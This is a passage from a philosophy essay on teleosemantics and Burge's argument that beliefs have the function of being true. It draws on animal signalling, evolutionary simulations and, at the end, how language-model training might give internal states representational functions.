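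John Haugeland has a different objection, which Mann and Pain also discuss. He imagines birds that eat butterflies. Most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow, and the birds have evolved a mechanism that stops them eating yellow ones. The mechanism also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, though butterflies with these stripes are generally safe to eat. Haugeland says we can't accuse the whole species of mistaking the stripes for yellow, because the mechanism normally works this way in healthy birds. He thinks genuine truth and falsity require an animal to be committed to things behaving consistently, so that it could in principle check one appearance against another. Mann and Pain reply that he hasn't shown that such a commitment couldn't itself depend on functions.

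A consumer-based theory seems to give a more direct answer. Avoiding butterflies helped these birds when the butterflies were poisonous, so the state represents "poisonous" rather than "yellow". The state is false in every bird that avoids a harmless striped butterfly. A whole species can therefore be wrong about something, though not about the thing Haugeland picked.

Mann and Pain complain that Burge requires states to be capable of truth or falsity but doesn't say what else is needed. They acknowledge in a note that this may be a little unfair, since he treats representation as something psychology already studies, rather than a notion philosophers must first explain in terms of others.

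### The price of a false alarm

Here is a similar but more ordinary example than Burge's. Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle in the grass, which comes from a predator 5% of the time and from the wind the rest of the time. The rabbit loses 100 units of fitness on average if it ignores a predator, 1 if it runs from the wind, and none if it runs from a predator. All these figures are invented.

If the rabbit stays put whenever it hears a rustle, it loses on average 0.05 × 100 = 5 units per rustle. If it always runs, it loses 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units, less than a fifth as much, even though 95% of the alarms are false. Running would still be better if only one rustle in 100 meant a predator. The average losses are equal when the chance of a predator is 1 in 101.

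A more accurate rabbit might even do worse. Suppose a mutation halves the number of false alarms but makes the rabbit miss one predator in ten. In 1,000 rustles, the original rabbit makes 950 mistakes, and the mutant makes only 480, of which 475 are false alarms and 5 are missed predators. But the mutant loses 475 units to false alarms and 500 to missed predators, or 975 in total, while the original loses 950. Selection would therefore favour the original, even though it is wrong about twice as often.

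Whether this case favors usefulness over truth, as it seems to, depends on what the alarm represents. If it represents that there is a predator, 95% of alarms are false. If it represents that there is a risk worth running from, all of them are true, because a 5% chance of a predator is well above the level that justifies running. Vicente points out that we might also say the animal in such a case represents only that there was a sound nearby, which would make it right every time too.

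On the "risk" reading, the alarm no longer supports the objection, because it is true as well as useful. But this reply seems too easy, because if we describe the content of a state as whatever makes the resulting behaviour worthwhile, truth and usefulness will always agree by definition. A single gust of wind could not make the rabbit mistaken, though the rabbit could still be mistaken if, for example, somebody moved it to an island with no predators.

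The "predator" reading seems better for a simple alarm. The rule Papineau applied to the vervets implies that the alarm represents a predator, because running saved this rabbit's ancestors only when one was in the grass and otherwise left them worse off. The 5% measures how good a sign the rustle is, not what is in the grass on a given occasion, since a fox is either there or it isn't. If a rabbit became more alarmed as the signs got stronger, and weighed this against how hungry it was, we would have much more reason to say that it represented a risk.

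If the alarm does mean "predator", then many of the alarms are false, as the objection says, but they support the objection less than they seemed to. Each false alarm lost the rabbit a unit and brought it no benefit. The habit of running at every rustle was beneficial because the alarm was sometimes true. Graham makes this point by distinguishing reliable mechanisms from effective ones. The alarm is unreliable, since it is usually wrong, but it is effective, since it nearly always goes off when there is a predator. Its accuracy on those occasions explains why the mechanism lasted. If there had never been any predators, the rabbits that ignored rustles would have done better.

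So the figures show that selection need not minimise the number of mistakes. Truth could still be the alarm's function, because rare successes can be enough to give something its function, as they are for sperm, very few of which fertilise an egg.

### Simulated animals

These figures show how accurate the rabbit's alarm would be, assuming that it is about predators. Donald Hoffman and his colleagues have tried to show that selection would not produce perceptions of such things at all. In the simplest game in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman 2010), two animals compete for three territories. Each territory contains between 1 and 100 units of food, and each animal takes one territory. An animal with the "truth" strategy sees exactly how much food is in each territory and takes the best one left. An animal with the "simple" strategy sees a territory as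 green if it has more than a certain amount of food, and as red otherwise. It picks a green one at random if it can.

Seeing more takes time, so an animal using the simple strategy always chooses before one using the truth strategy. It also takes energy, and each animal uses some for every bit of information (the amount in the answer to one yes-or-no question). To look at the three territories, an animal uses 3 bits with the simple strategy and about 20 with the truth strategy. How well each strategy does in one generation determines how common it is in the next.

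The simple strategy does best with its boundary at about 58. The game's equations then give simple an average of 70 units of food when it meets truth, and give truth 55, even before subtracting the energy each uses. Simple drives truth to extinction for most positions of the boundary. Truth can do better in more complicated worlds. With two unrelated resources in each territory, it survives against the best version of simple if each bit of information uses less than about 0.2 units of energy.

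This shows that seeing everything can be a disadvantage, not that falsehood beats truth. The truth strategy loses in the basic game because it is slow, and would get about 75 units if its users chose first. The simple strategy's perceptions aren't false, because every green territory does contain more food than every red one. Mark and colleagues recognise this, which is why they went on to test perceptions that don't even get the order of food quantities right.

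In these further games, Mark and colleagues gave the highest payoff to middling amounts of a resource, because more is not always better. A thirsty mouse, for example, may get more out of a little dew than out of a large lake. They compared perceptions that preserve the order of the amounts with perceptions that follow the payoffs. An animal with the second kind may see very small and very large amounts as the same colour, since both are nearly worthless to it. Mark and colleagues call this an interface strategy, because the icons on a computer screen also help people get things done without resembling what goes on inside the computer. Interface strategies could drive the order-preserving ones to extinction.

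In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, Hoffman makes the stronger claim that perceptions tuned to fitness generally outcompete accurate ones of equal complexity. If so, the resources needed to obtain information don't fully explain their advantage.

Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reproduces the basic result and then changes one assumption. In his version, an animal chooses among three items by a quantity it can detect, such as a banana's colour on a scale from green through yellow to black. Its perceptual system sorts this quantity into four ranked signals, and the animal picks the item with the highest-ranked signal. If the best bananas are in the middle of the scale, an interface strategy wins, because an animal whose signals preserve the order of the colours has to rank black bananas at least as high as yellow ones.

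The change comes from bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and also by the colour of the bark. Martínez supposes that a weak smell is best when the bark is dark and a strong smell is best when it is light, and that each colour is equally common. The beetle's sense of smell has no access to the colour. Another part of the beetle combines the two, looking for the lowest-ranked smell on dark trees and the highest-ranked on light ones. Here are the average payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

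| What determines the payoff | Best order-preserving strategy | Best interface strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity, best in the middle | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Smell and bark colour together | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The interface strategy fails in the second case because it signals "good" for both weak and strong smells, so the beetle can't tell which it has found. The sense of smell does better when it signals how strong the smell is and the rest of the beetle works out what to do. Martínez found that this holds as long as the best smells for the two kinds of tree are reasonably far apart.

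"Truth" is a fairly weak notion in this model. It only requires signals to preserve the order of an objective quantity, and the best strategy still places its boundaries wherever they are most useful. The model doesn't show how many real animals are in the beetle's position, but it does show that Hoffman's result depends on a direct route from one signal to one action. Angelucci and colleagues argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that Hoffman's model also neglects changes in the environment, and that at least partly accurate perception does better once these are included.

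A similar argument applies to animals with several goals. Suppose an animal needs shallow water to drink from and deep water to hide in. If it could see only which pools were good for drinking, that wouldn't help it hide. Two separate signals might be enough for two goals, but this becomes clumsy as the number of goals grows. Perceiving how deep the water is would serve them all.

Even Hoffman's winning strategy may represent things truly. If an animal sees both puddles and lakes as red, and always avoids red things because they are worthless to it, a consumer-based theory would say that red means "worthless", which is true of both. Martínez notes that "truth" in this literature means truth about things that don't depend on the animal, which is different from truth about what is useful to it. So the simulations are mainly evidence about whether animals represent depths and distances or only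 what is good and bad for them. They don't show that selection favours states that are false by the standard their own functions set.

### Useful falsehoods

Some human beliefs may be harder to explain in this way. Martínez cites Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett (2009) for the point that false beliefs are sometimes adaptive. Suppose a salesman of about average ability believes he is better than most of his colleagues. Because he believes this, he keeps trying after customers turn him down, and he sells more than he would if he knew the truth.

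We can't save the link between truth and usefulness by saying that his belief really means "it is worth trying again". He also uses it when he decides whether to ask for a rise or bet a colleague that he will sell more this month. If he makes the bet, he will probably regret it. According to Papineau's formula, the belief's content has to fit all the desires it might combine with, and the bet would be a good one if he really were better. So the belief is false, and that is why it is useful in one part of his life.

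How much this matters depends on what produced the salesman's belief. It may come from the same mechanism as his other beliefs about people, one that lasted because the beliefs it produced were usually accurate. In that case his good opinion of himself is a lucky mistake, and its usefulness doesn't change what the mechanism is for, just as stopping a bullet doesn't change what a soldier's Bible is for. But there might be a separate mechanism that makes people overrate themselves, which lasted because overrating themselves helped their ancestors. Its function would be to produce overestimates, so it would be working properly when it gave the salesman a false belief about himself.

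I don't see how to rule out mechanisms like this in advance. If they exist, some of what produces our beliefs has usefulness, not truth, as its function. This wouldn't show that the same holds for the rest, just as a few white lies don't show that people speak only to deceive. The overestimate is useful partly because the man takes it to be true. It makes him persist because he uses it in planning as he would any other belief, and such planning would be of little use if most of the beliefs he relied on were wrong.

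### When truth explains why a mechanism lasted

On the selected-effect theory, a mechanism has the function of producing true beliefs if it lasted because it produced true ones. Some mechanism in the dog makes it expect its owner. For truth to explain why this mechanism lasted, the expectations it produced must have affected what the dog or its ancestors did. The perceptions of Graham's immobile animals do not meet this condition, however accurate they are.

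The benefits must also have depended on the expectations being true. Running to the door meets this condition if it was good for the dog because its owner then fed it, but not if it was good only as exercise, which the dog would have got whether or not anybody was there. The expectation needn't have been right very often, as the rabbit shows, but when it helped, it must have helped because it was right.

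So far this would also fit a mechanism that did only one thing. To decide whether its function is truth or one particular benefit, we should look at how many different things its states are good for. Suppose that when a dog expects its owner, it runs to the door, gets down from the sofa and drops the slipper it has been chewing. Getting fed, keeping out of trouble and saving a slipper for later have little in common. But each response suits the situation only if the owner is there, so the truth of the expectation gives a single explanation for benefits we would otherwise have to explain separately. The case is stronger if the mechanism, like the bark beetle's sense of smell, has no access to something the best response depends on, because then it can't simply signal what to do.

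Accuracy must also have been worth the time and energy it took, which limits how much detail we should expect beliefs to have. A dog that worked out its owner's exact distance from the door might not get off the sofa in time.

Finally, one can ask what would have happened to a rival that made fewer mistakes without being slower, using more energy or making any new mistakes. When rabbits heard a rustle, such a rival could have told foxes from the wind and saved 0.95 units each time, so the other rabbits' false alarms were only losses that came with detecting real foxes. With the special mechanism for inflating people's opinions of themselves, the more accurate rival would have done worse, because the mechanism was useful through its mistakes. Burge's animal falls in between. A rival that never ran from nothing might have got too little exercise, but one that missed fewer predators would still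 have done better. Truth could then be one of the functions of the animal's alarm even though not every false alarm was a loss.

The answer may differ between mechanisms in the same animal. The salesman's beliefs about where he parked his car have probably had to be true to be useful to him, whatever produced his belief about how well he sells.

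## Burge's argument that every belief has the function of being true

Suppose a special mechanism does make the salesman overrate himself. When he falsely believes that he outsells his colleagues, the mechanism is working as it should, but something still seems wrong with the belief. In *Entitlement* (2020), Burge explains this by arguing that every belief, however it came about, has the function of being true. He holds that we can work this out from what belief is, without studying anyone's evolution or learning.

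Part of the argument dates from 2003. Burge's "Perceptual Entitlement", from that year, contains the first premise and stresses the difference between being true and being useful, but leaves the rest implicit. The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any belief that is not true fails in a certain way as a belief, and any belief that is true succeeds in that way.
2. Nothing can succeed or fail unless there is a function, goal, aim or purpose for it to succeed or fail at.
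3. Beliefs do not themselves have goals, aims or purposes.
4. So a true belief fulfils a function, and a false belief fails to fulfil it.
5. A false belief necessarily fails at this function. But it need not fail at any practical function, because a false belief could be useful and a true one harmful.
6. All biological functions are practical, since they contribute in some way to surviving long enough to reproduce.
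7. So the function that a false belief fails to fulfil is neither biological nor practical in any other way.

Burge calls the function of being true a representational function. He argues similarly that perceptions have the function of being accurate. Inferences have the function of preserving truth, meaning they should not lead from true beliefs to a false one. The woman at the station therefore went wrong in two ways. Her belief that the train had gone was false, and she had inferred it from the true belief that the board was blank.

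The third step is about the belief rather than the believer. The woman may want to find out whether the train has gone, but her belief doesn't want anything, and Burge calls talk of the aim of belief "at best metaphorical". On his view, a belief's function does not depend on anyone's caring whether the belief is true. If the woman's belief is false, she has failed to find out what she wanted to know, but her belief has also failed to fulfill its function. The teacher's belief about who broke the window would fail in the same way if it were false, even though the teacher did not want that belief.

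### Useful falsehoods and biological failure

Teleosemanticists have most reason to question the fifth step. Its logic is sound, since if a false belief must fail at one function but not at another, the two functions must be different. But being useful isn't the same as fulfilling a function. The soldier's Bible was useful when it stopped a bullet, though stopping bullets wasn't its function. A teleosemanticist can likewise say that a false belief that happens to help somebody has still failed to fulfill its biological function.

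To rule this out, Burge needs a possible belief that could be false without any biological failure. Swampman's beliefs would be an example, since nothing in him has a biological function, but Millikan denies that he has any beliefs. So the fifth step won't persuade someone who already thinks that beliefs require the right sort of history.

The salesman may be a better example for Burge, because he is much less far-fetched and the mechanism that made him overrate himself performed its function. A consumer-based theorist can still find a biological failure by looking at what uses the belief. The salesman relies on it when he decides whether to bet on his sales, and the mechanism that makes such decisions presumably evolved to work with true beliefs. This reply seems to handle the salesman's case, but it works only because he uses this belief the same way he uses his other beliefs.

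### What Burge takes to be a priori

Burge thinks we know a priori that a false belief is a failure, because understanding what a belief is includes understanding that it fails in a certain way if it isn't true. People need this understanding to think about beliefs, but not to have them.

Some things, such as a false proposition that nobody has ever considered, can be false without failing at anything. Burge therefore has to say which states can fail, and he calls them committal. A committal state has a representational function, and whether it fulfils that function depends on whether its content is, was or becomes true or accurate. Perception, belief, memory, expectation and intention are all committal. If the woman at the station intends to catch the last train and misses it, her intention has failed because its content never became true.

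Supposing something for the sake of argument is not committal, and neither is playful imagining. If the woman supposes that the train is an hour late, to work out when she would get home, and the train is in fact on time, her supposition is not at fault. People can also use their imaginations for purposes that require accuracy, as when a teacher asks a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as it really was. If the pupil gets the battle wrong, he fails at the exercise because the teacher asked for accuracy, though the same mental pictures would have been fine in a daydream.

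Burge adds that nobody can renounce the committal character of a state. The salesman can't protect his belief from failure by announcing that he doesn't care whether it is true. If he really treated it as a pleasant fantasy and never relied on it when money was at stake, we would have reason to doubt that he still believed it.

A priori claims are not always obvious, and a philosopher may have the concept of belief and still reject this one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge argued in earlier work that people can think about sofas even if they have radically unusual theories of what sofas are. Similarly, someone who denies that falsity is a failure can still be thinking about beliefs. Her denial doesn't refute Burge, but he can't dismiss it as ignorance of what the word "belief" means.

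### Does belief have other functions?

Burge tests whether belief has further functions by asking, for each candidate, whether every belief that didn't fulfil it would thereby fail as a belief. Falling short of some other standard isn't enough. A belief that isn't knowledge falls short of the standard for knowledge, but that alone doesn't show that it fails as a belief, just as a chair that falls short of the standard for beds may be a perfectly good chair.

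Understanding fails this test. To understand something, in Burge's sense, is to grasp what explains it. A belief that there is a cup on the table, formed just by looking, explains nothing, but it is not defective as a result.

Burge thinks a belief can fall short of knowledge without being defective as a belief. He imagines someone who is about to draw a ball, without looking, from a bowl in which she knows that nine-tenths of the balls are red and one-tenth are green. She correctly believes that the ball will be red. She doesn't know that it will be, because her evidence would have been the same if she had been about to draw a green one. To know, she would have needed something more that helped to explain why this particular ball would be red. Burge says the same about his own belief, based on weather patterns, that it would not rain in Los Angeles in the first week of October 2023.

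He also compares two remarks the woman with the bowl might make. If she says "I believe that it will be red, but I don't know that it will", she may just be sensibly modest. If she says "I believe that it will be red, but it won't be", there is something wrong with her beliefs. Burge concludes that belief does not have the function of being knowledge.

Burge reaches the opposite verdict about support, concluding that beliefs also have an epistemic function (one to do with knowledge), which is to have some support. Suppose she had known nothing about what was in the bowl and had still believed, for no reason, that the ball would be red. If it was red, her belief would have fulfilled its representational function, but Burge thinks that any belief without support fails in another way. He is less sure that beliefs must have enough support to be worth holding outright, because a person might properly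 hold a belief tentatively on slight evidence. He does think that the strength of a belief should match its support, and that believers should take account of any information they have against it.

A well-supported belief can easily be false. If the woman drew a ball ten times, putting it back each time, and always believed that it would be red, she would be wrong about once on average. All ten beliefs would be equally well supported. On Burge's view, any false one would fail at its representational function, but none of the ten would fail at its epistemic function.

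The claim that unsupported beliefs are defective seems less secure than the claim that false ones are. When a hunch turns out to be right, we might criticise the person for jumping to conclusions but find nothing wrong with her belief. If a lack of support is a defect in the belief itself, we can fairly ask why a lack of knowledge is not.

### Simion's case for knowledge

Like Burge, Mona Simion argues a priori, but she starts from the system that forms beliefs and concludes that its function is to produce knowledge. In *Knowledge Comes First*, she says that the system's main function is to form beliefs and that beliefs are devices for representing, so its main function is to represent. She expects the step from representing to knowing to meet the most resistance, because representation seems to be about truth. She defends it by considering beliefs that fall short of knowledge, including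 hunches and beliefs that are true by luck.

Simion has also compared the function of forming beliefs with that of the heart. The heart's function is to pump blood round the body, and it would be odd to say it has a separate function of just pumping. Similarly, knowing something includes being right about it, so truth may be only part of the function of forming beliefs, as pumping is only part of the heart's function.

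Burge uses the heart to make almost the opposite point. He says its function is to pump blood well enough for the animal to survive and reproduce. A heart that pumps very efficiently is a better heart, but it does more than its function requires. He thinks knowledge is similarly a particularly good way of having a true belief, because the belief is not true by accident, but a belief can fulfil its function without being knowledge.

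The example of the bowl is meant to show this, but some philosophers who give knowledge priority will not accept it, because they think that statistics alone never justify an outright belief. They would say that the woman should believe only that the ball will probably be red, and that her belief is defective because it goes further. They could also point out that "It will be red, but I don't know that it will" sounds worse than the remark Burge chose. That may be because people usually imply that they know something will happen when they say outright that it will, but not when they say they believe it will.

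Some of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish the system from the beliefs it forms. Suppose a postman misreads an address and by luck delivers the letter to the right house. The letter has reached the right place, but the postal service hasn't worked as it should. Similarly, a lucky true belief could fulfill its own function even though the system that formed it didn't. Burge wouldn't accept this compromise, because he doubts that psychological systems literally have the function of producing knowledge, though he grants that people may aim at knowledge. But his doubt concerns the system, and Simion's argument about the system doesn't show that a lucky true belief is itself a failure. Both think that a false belief is a failure, since nobody can know something false.

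### Is a false belief always a failure?

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that believing something false need not be wrong. He agrees that true beliefs often matter. Doctors, for example, have a moral duty to find out which treatments work. But he thinks that when believing the truth is good, it is good for the same sorts of reasons as other things, such as that it helps somebody or that somebody enjoys it. Papineau says that nothing is wrong with a man having a false belief about the names of the kings of ancient Assyria if he keeps it to himself and never acts on it.

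He also describes John, who has an untreatable form of cancer that is common in his family. John feels well, is confident that he doesn't have it, and never takes the test. His false belief spares him a good deal of misery. Anyone who thinks that believing falsely is wrong in its own special way should be able to say how that wrong compares with the misery, but it is hard to see how they could. Papineau thinks it is better to say that there is no such wrong.

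We do call John's belief "incorrect" and perhaps "unjustified". Papineau replies that "incorrect" here just means "false", and that "unjustified" assumes avoiding falsehood is worthwhile. Similarly, when we call a chess move the best one available, we assume that winning is worthwhile. If a player doesn't care about winning, and her opponent would be very upset to lose, it doesn't follow that she ought to make the best move.

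Burge could accept nearly all of this. He uses "norm" to mean a standard for fulfilling a function or contributing to its fulfilment, and such a standard need not guide anyone, as Graham and Pedersen note in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (2020). Burge also says he assesses beliefs one at a time and makes no claim about how to weigh their successes and failures against each other. So he can say that John's belief fails as a belief even though John is better off with it. Similarly, a weak heart still functions poorly even if it saves a man's life by keeping him out of a war.

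Papineau thinks that beliefs have the biological function of fitting the way the world is. To fulfil it, they have to respond to evidence rather than wishes, and he suggests that this is why we can't help matching our beliefs to the evidence we have. But he denies that this shows what we ought to believe. Human hormones evolved to make us aggressive in competition, and nobody infers that we ought to be aggressive. He and Burge agree that beliefs have a function that false ones don't fulfil, and neither thinks that this alone shows what anyone ought to do, but they disagree about where the function comes from.

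Their agreement is awkward for Burge because, if "incorrect" only means "false", calling a belief incorrect doesn't support the first premise of his argument. He needs the contrast with supposing, which suggests that falsity counts against a belief in a way it doesn't count against a supposition. But Papineau can also explain this contrast, by saying that beliefs and suppositions have different biological functions. The contrast is therefore good evidence that false beliefs fail at something, but much weaker evidence that they fail at something other than a biological function.

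Papineau also imagines "schmelievers". They have states that track the truth and guide their actions just as our beliefs do, but their society has no general rule that such states should be true, and they are not sensitive to one. He uses them to argue against philosophers who think believers must be guided by a norm of truth. Burge doesn't think this, so he would presumably say that schmelievers have beliefs, which fail when they are false.

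### From the function to warrant

Burge uses representational functions to explain warrant, which is roughly what makes a belief worth holding and helps to make it knowledge. He calls a warrant that consists in having a reason a justification, and a warrant without a reason an entitlement. The blank board gives the woman at the station a reason to believe that the train has gone, but she has no such reason to believe that the board is blank, since she simply saw that it was. Part of his case for entitlement, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that young children and some animals seem to have warranted beliefs without reasoning from their experiences.

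A warranted belief can be false. If someone mistakes a perfect wax copy for an apple, her eyes and mind may be working properly, and Burge calls this kind of mistake brute error. But for her belief to be warranted, the way she formed it has to tend to produce true beliefs in normal conditions. A state can have the function of being accurate without meeting this requirement. Silins, in *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement*, notes that Burge allows a rabbit's representations of danger to be unreliable, provided that they occur against a background of some success. So if 95% of these representations are inaccurate, all of them have the function of being accurate, but even the accurate ones don't entitle the rabbit to believe that it is in danger.

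Theories that connect warrant with reliability have trouble with victims of massive deception. A demon might give a woman experiences exactly like an ordinary person's, although nothing around her is as it seems. Graham (2019), in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, says there is a strong and widespread intuition that her beliefs are warranted, even though her way of forming them now leads only to false ones. Burge agrees if her perceptual system is working normally and would be reliable in its normal environment. By "normal environment" he means the one that explains how her perceptual states came to represent what they do.

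Graham likes this verdict but thinks Burge hasn't adequately explained why reliability in one environment should give someone warrant in another. In Graham's own theory, perception has the selected-effect function of reliably producing true beliefs, and a perceptual belief is warranted if the system that produced it was working normally. A system can work normally even in very strange surroundings. Graham compares such a system to a heart that a surgeon has removed from the body and connected to pipes full of orange juice. The heart is working as it should even though it isn't pumping blood.

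Graham and Burge therefore agree about the demon's victim, and about children who cannot give reasons for what they see. But for Graham the functions that matter to warrant come from what perception did for earlier perceivers, whereas for Burge they come from the nature of perception and belief. This matters for Graham's own example of immobile animals, whose perceptions are accurate but no longer have any biological function. If warrant depends on history in the way Graham suggests, those perceptions presumably can't warrant any beliefs, however reliable they are, but Burge need not accept this conclusion.

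Silins agrees that perception can give children and animals entitlements, but he doesn't think Burge has shown that a perceptual state must be non-accidentally reliable to provide one. He also favours theories that give consciousness a larger role, whereas on Burge's theory it needn't have any. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can respond to things in front of them without visually experiencing those things. On Burge's theory, if such a person's perceptual states were reliable in the right way, she could be as warranted in her perceptual beliefs as anyone else.

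In Burge's defence, warrant is supposed to be a good route to truth, and it is not obvious how the conscious character of an experience would help with that. Silins acknowledges that anyone who explains warrant entirely by what experiences are like needs to answer this. But the dispute does not affect whether beliefs have the function of being true. If a woman with blindsight believes there is a chair in front of her, and there isn't, her belief is mistaken whether or not she had a warrant for it.

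### Does Burge leave the function unexplained?

A teleosemanticist can explain how beliefs come to have the function of being true. Burge argues that a false belief must fail at some function and that this function cannot be practical, but he then names the function without explaining how beliefs come to have it. Mann and Pain similarly complained that he doesn't say what makes states capable of being true or false.

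Burge would probably say that they are asking for the wrong sort of explanation, since psychology already studies representation successfully without one. He also has something to say about how perceptions get their content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that perceptual states must depend partly on causal relations between the perceiver and the environment. (This seems to be bad news for Swampman, who has not interacted with anything when he first appears. Burge may therefore have to agree with Millikan that Swampman can't yet see a house as a house, though not because he lacks a history of natural selection.)

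Causal relations may help to explain why a perception represents apples and not pears, but they don't explain why it is a failure to have that perception when no apple is there. If someone leaves an apple on a cushion and then takes it away, the dent that remains hasn't failed at anything. So teleosemantics still seems to have something to explain.

Even if Burge is right that we can know the function of belief a priori, we can still ask how anything came to be a belief. Anyone who understands the word "thermometer" knows that a thermometer which shows the wrong temperature has failed as a thermometer. But the object on the kitchen wall is a thermometer because somebody made it or put it there to measure the temperature. A teleosemanticist can likewise agree that false beliefs fail because of what beliefs are, and use selection or learning to explain how anything came to be a belief. Burge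 thinks that the fifth step of his argument rules this out, but it doesn't, because it doesn't show that there could be beliefs without biological functions.

### What follows if a system has beliefs

Burge concludes that if something has beliefs, then it has states whose function is to be true. This doesn't tell us whether a particular animal or machine has any beliefs, just as knowing what a thermometer is for doesn't tell us whether a strip of metal on the wall is one. To find out, we have to investigate the animal or machine.

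In *Knowledge Comes First*, Simion says this about her own argument and cites Burge in support. She imagines creatures that use the same mechanisms we use for representing things to digest instead. Nobody could rule out just by thinking that our own eyes are for digesting too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge likewise holds that the existence of perceptual states is an empirical fact, though he thinks we can know a priori some of what it takes to be one.

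What Burge's argument can show therefore depends a lot on what we count as evidence that a system has beliefs. Suppose researchers find a state in some animal that arises from evidence and guides the animal towards whatever it wants. Many philosophers would say that this is enough to make the state a belief. If they are right, Burge's first premise implies that any state with this role fails when it is false, and someone who doubts this can reasonably ask why. If they are wrong, because a belief must also be a state whose falsity is a failure, then the researchers must show that the state meets this condition before they can call it a belief. They can't use Burge's argument to show this, because they could apply it only if they already knew that the state was a belief. They might do better to ask what the animal's ancestors gained from having such states, or what the animal itself has learned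 by having them.

Even if an animal certainly has beliefs, it may be hard to tell which of its states are beliefs. Suppose some activity in a rat's brain corresponds to a maze route that leads to a dead end. The rat has made a mistake if it is remembering the way to the food, but not yet if it is only considering a route it might try. Both conclusions follow from what Burge says about committal states, but it would take experiments to show which the rat was doing.

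## Assigning functions to the internal states of a trained model

Researchers who want to know whether the rat is remembering a route can ask how remembering routes has benefited rats. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no ancestors and no need for food, but it has been trained. Several philosophers think this training history can give functions to the model's internal states, much as learning gives functions to the rat's.

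We can ask whether anything in a model has the function of being true, and if so, whether it got that function from training or from the people who use the model, without first deciding whether the model has beliefs. Whether models have beliefs is still unclear. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) reply to several sceptical arguments and suggest that models' behaviour in games is some evidence of the kind of planning that goes with beliefs and desires, but they don't think the data settle the question.

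### What training keeps

A language model is a network of simple calculating units with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of calculation, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Its internal states are the patterns of numbers it computes along the way.

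In the first stage of training, the model gets passages from books and web pages, and an algorithm compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 after "The capital of Australia is", and the text continues with "Canberra". The penalty is about 0.51, but it would have been about 0.11 if the probability had been 0.9. The algorithm changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

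This procedure doesn't check which city is Australia's capital. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the sentences that begin this way continue with "Sydney" because their writers were wrong. A model that gave Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% would be nearly certain of the right answer, but its average penalty would be 1.39. A model that gave them 70% and 30% would have an average penalty of 0.61. So this stage selects for matching what people write, including their mistakes.

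In the second stage, developers usually train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on judgements about which of two responses is better. This second step is called preference fine-tuning. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the second network, while limiting how far its behaviour changes. A newer method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred answers directly, without a second network. Both methods select for answers that raters approve of, even when those answers are false. For example, a rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will tend to prefer an answer that agrees.

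It is less obvious that either stage is the kind of selection that gives things functions. Learning to predict text looks less like evolution than the pigeon's pecking does, because the algorithm adjusts parameters and doesn't make many copies of a state and discard the poor ones. Reinforcement is closer, because the model produces various answers and the kinds that score well become more common. But the broader theories of Garson and Shea don't require copying, and a procedure that strengthens whatever reduces the penalty seems to satisfy them.

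This doesn't give a function to every pattern that researchers can find in a trained model. Some are presumably by-products of others, like the thumping of the heart.

### Two conditions for being about the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) take two conditions from teleosemantics. A state inside a model represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for carrying that information. The model must also use the information when it produces text. They claim that a model's states can be about the world whether or not anybody interprets them, but not that models understand anything or have any conception of truth.

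A state carries information about something if the two go together because of some causal connection, as smoke goes with fire. A model that has only received text has no direct causal connection with Canberra. But people who had been there or read about it wrote much of the text about Canberra, and what they wrote depended partly on what the city is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have told them.

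*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) is more sceptical of this chain. It describes a model as learning patterns in how people talk about the world, without ever reaching the world itself. Another problem, which Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is that we often talk about the past, the future, mere possibilities and fiction, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby.

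That seems right about the coconut, but a model can carry information about coconuts in general without knowing where the nearest one is. If coconuts had grown underground, people would have written different things about them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) calls whatever reference a model has "derivative", because people's dealings with the world shape their language before the language shapes the model. A teleosemanticist can accept this description, since it concerns how the information got into the model.

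Selection is the harder condition to meet. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), a teleosemanticist must claim that models have functions directed at particular things in the world, and that representing those things helps fulfil those functions. The obvious function of a language model is to predict the next token, and it can succeed or fail at this whether or not the text is true.

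Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting tokens is only the model's "proximate" function, and that by predicting tokens it may also perform "ultimate" functions, such as describing the world accurately. The heart similarly feeds the body's tissues by pumping blood. But feeding tissues is a function of the heart because hearts lasted only in bodies whose tissues they fed. To show that a model has the function of describing the world accurately, one has to find something in its training that selected for accuracy in a similar way.

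### The route through fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière think preference fine-tuning is the clearest case. They imagine judges who rank pairs of answers solely by how much truth and how little falsehood each contains. Direct preference optimization then makes the more accurate kind of answer more probable. If an internal state helped produce these answers by carrying information about Australia, training strengthened it for that reason, so it has the function of carrying that information. When the model says something false, the state may have failed to perform this function, but it doesn't lose the function, so a model that makes things up fairly often can still have states about the world.

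This argument rests on an imagined example, and its conclusion depends on what the judges reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge this by limiting the claim to training in which factual accuracy is an explicit criterion, and to the subjects on which it had some emphasis. They add that helpfulness and harmlessness, two other common criteria, also depend on the world, because a recipe helps a cook only if it works. But judges usually read the recipe without cooking it, so they don't test whether it works.

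### What prediction alone can do

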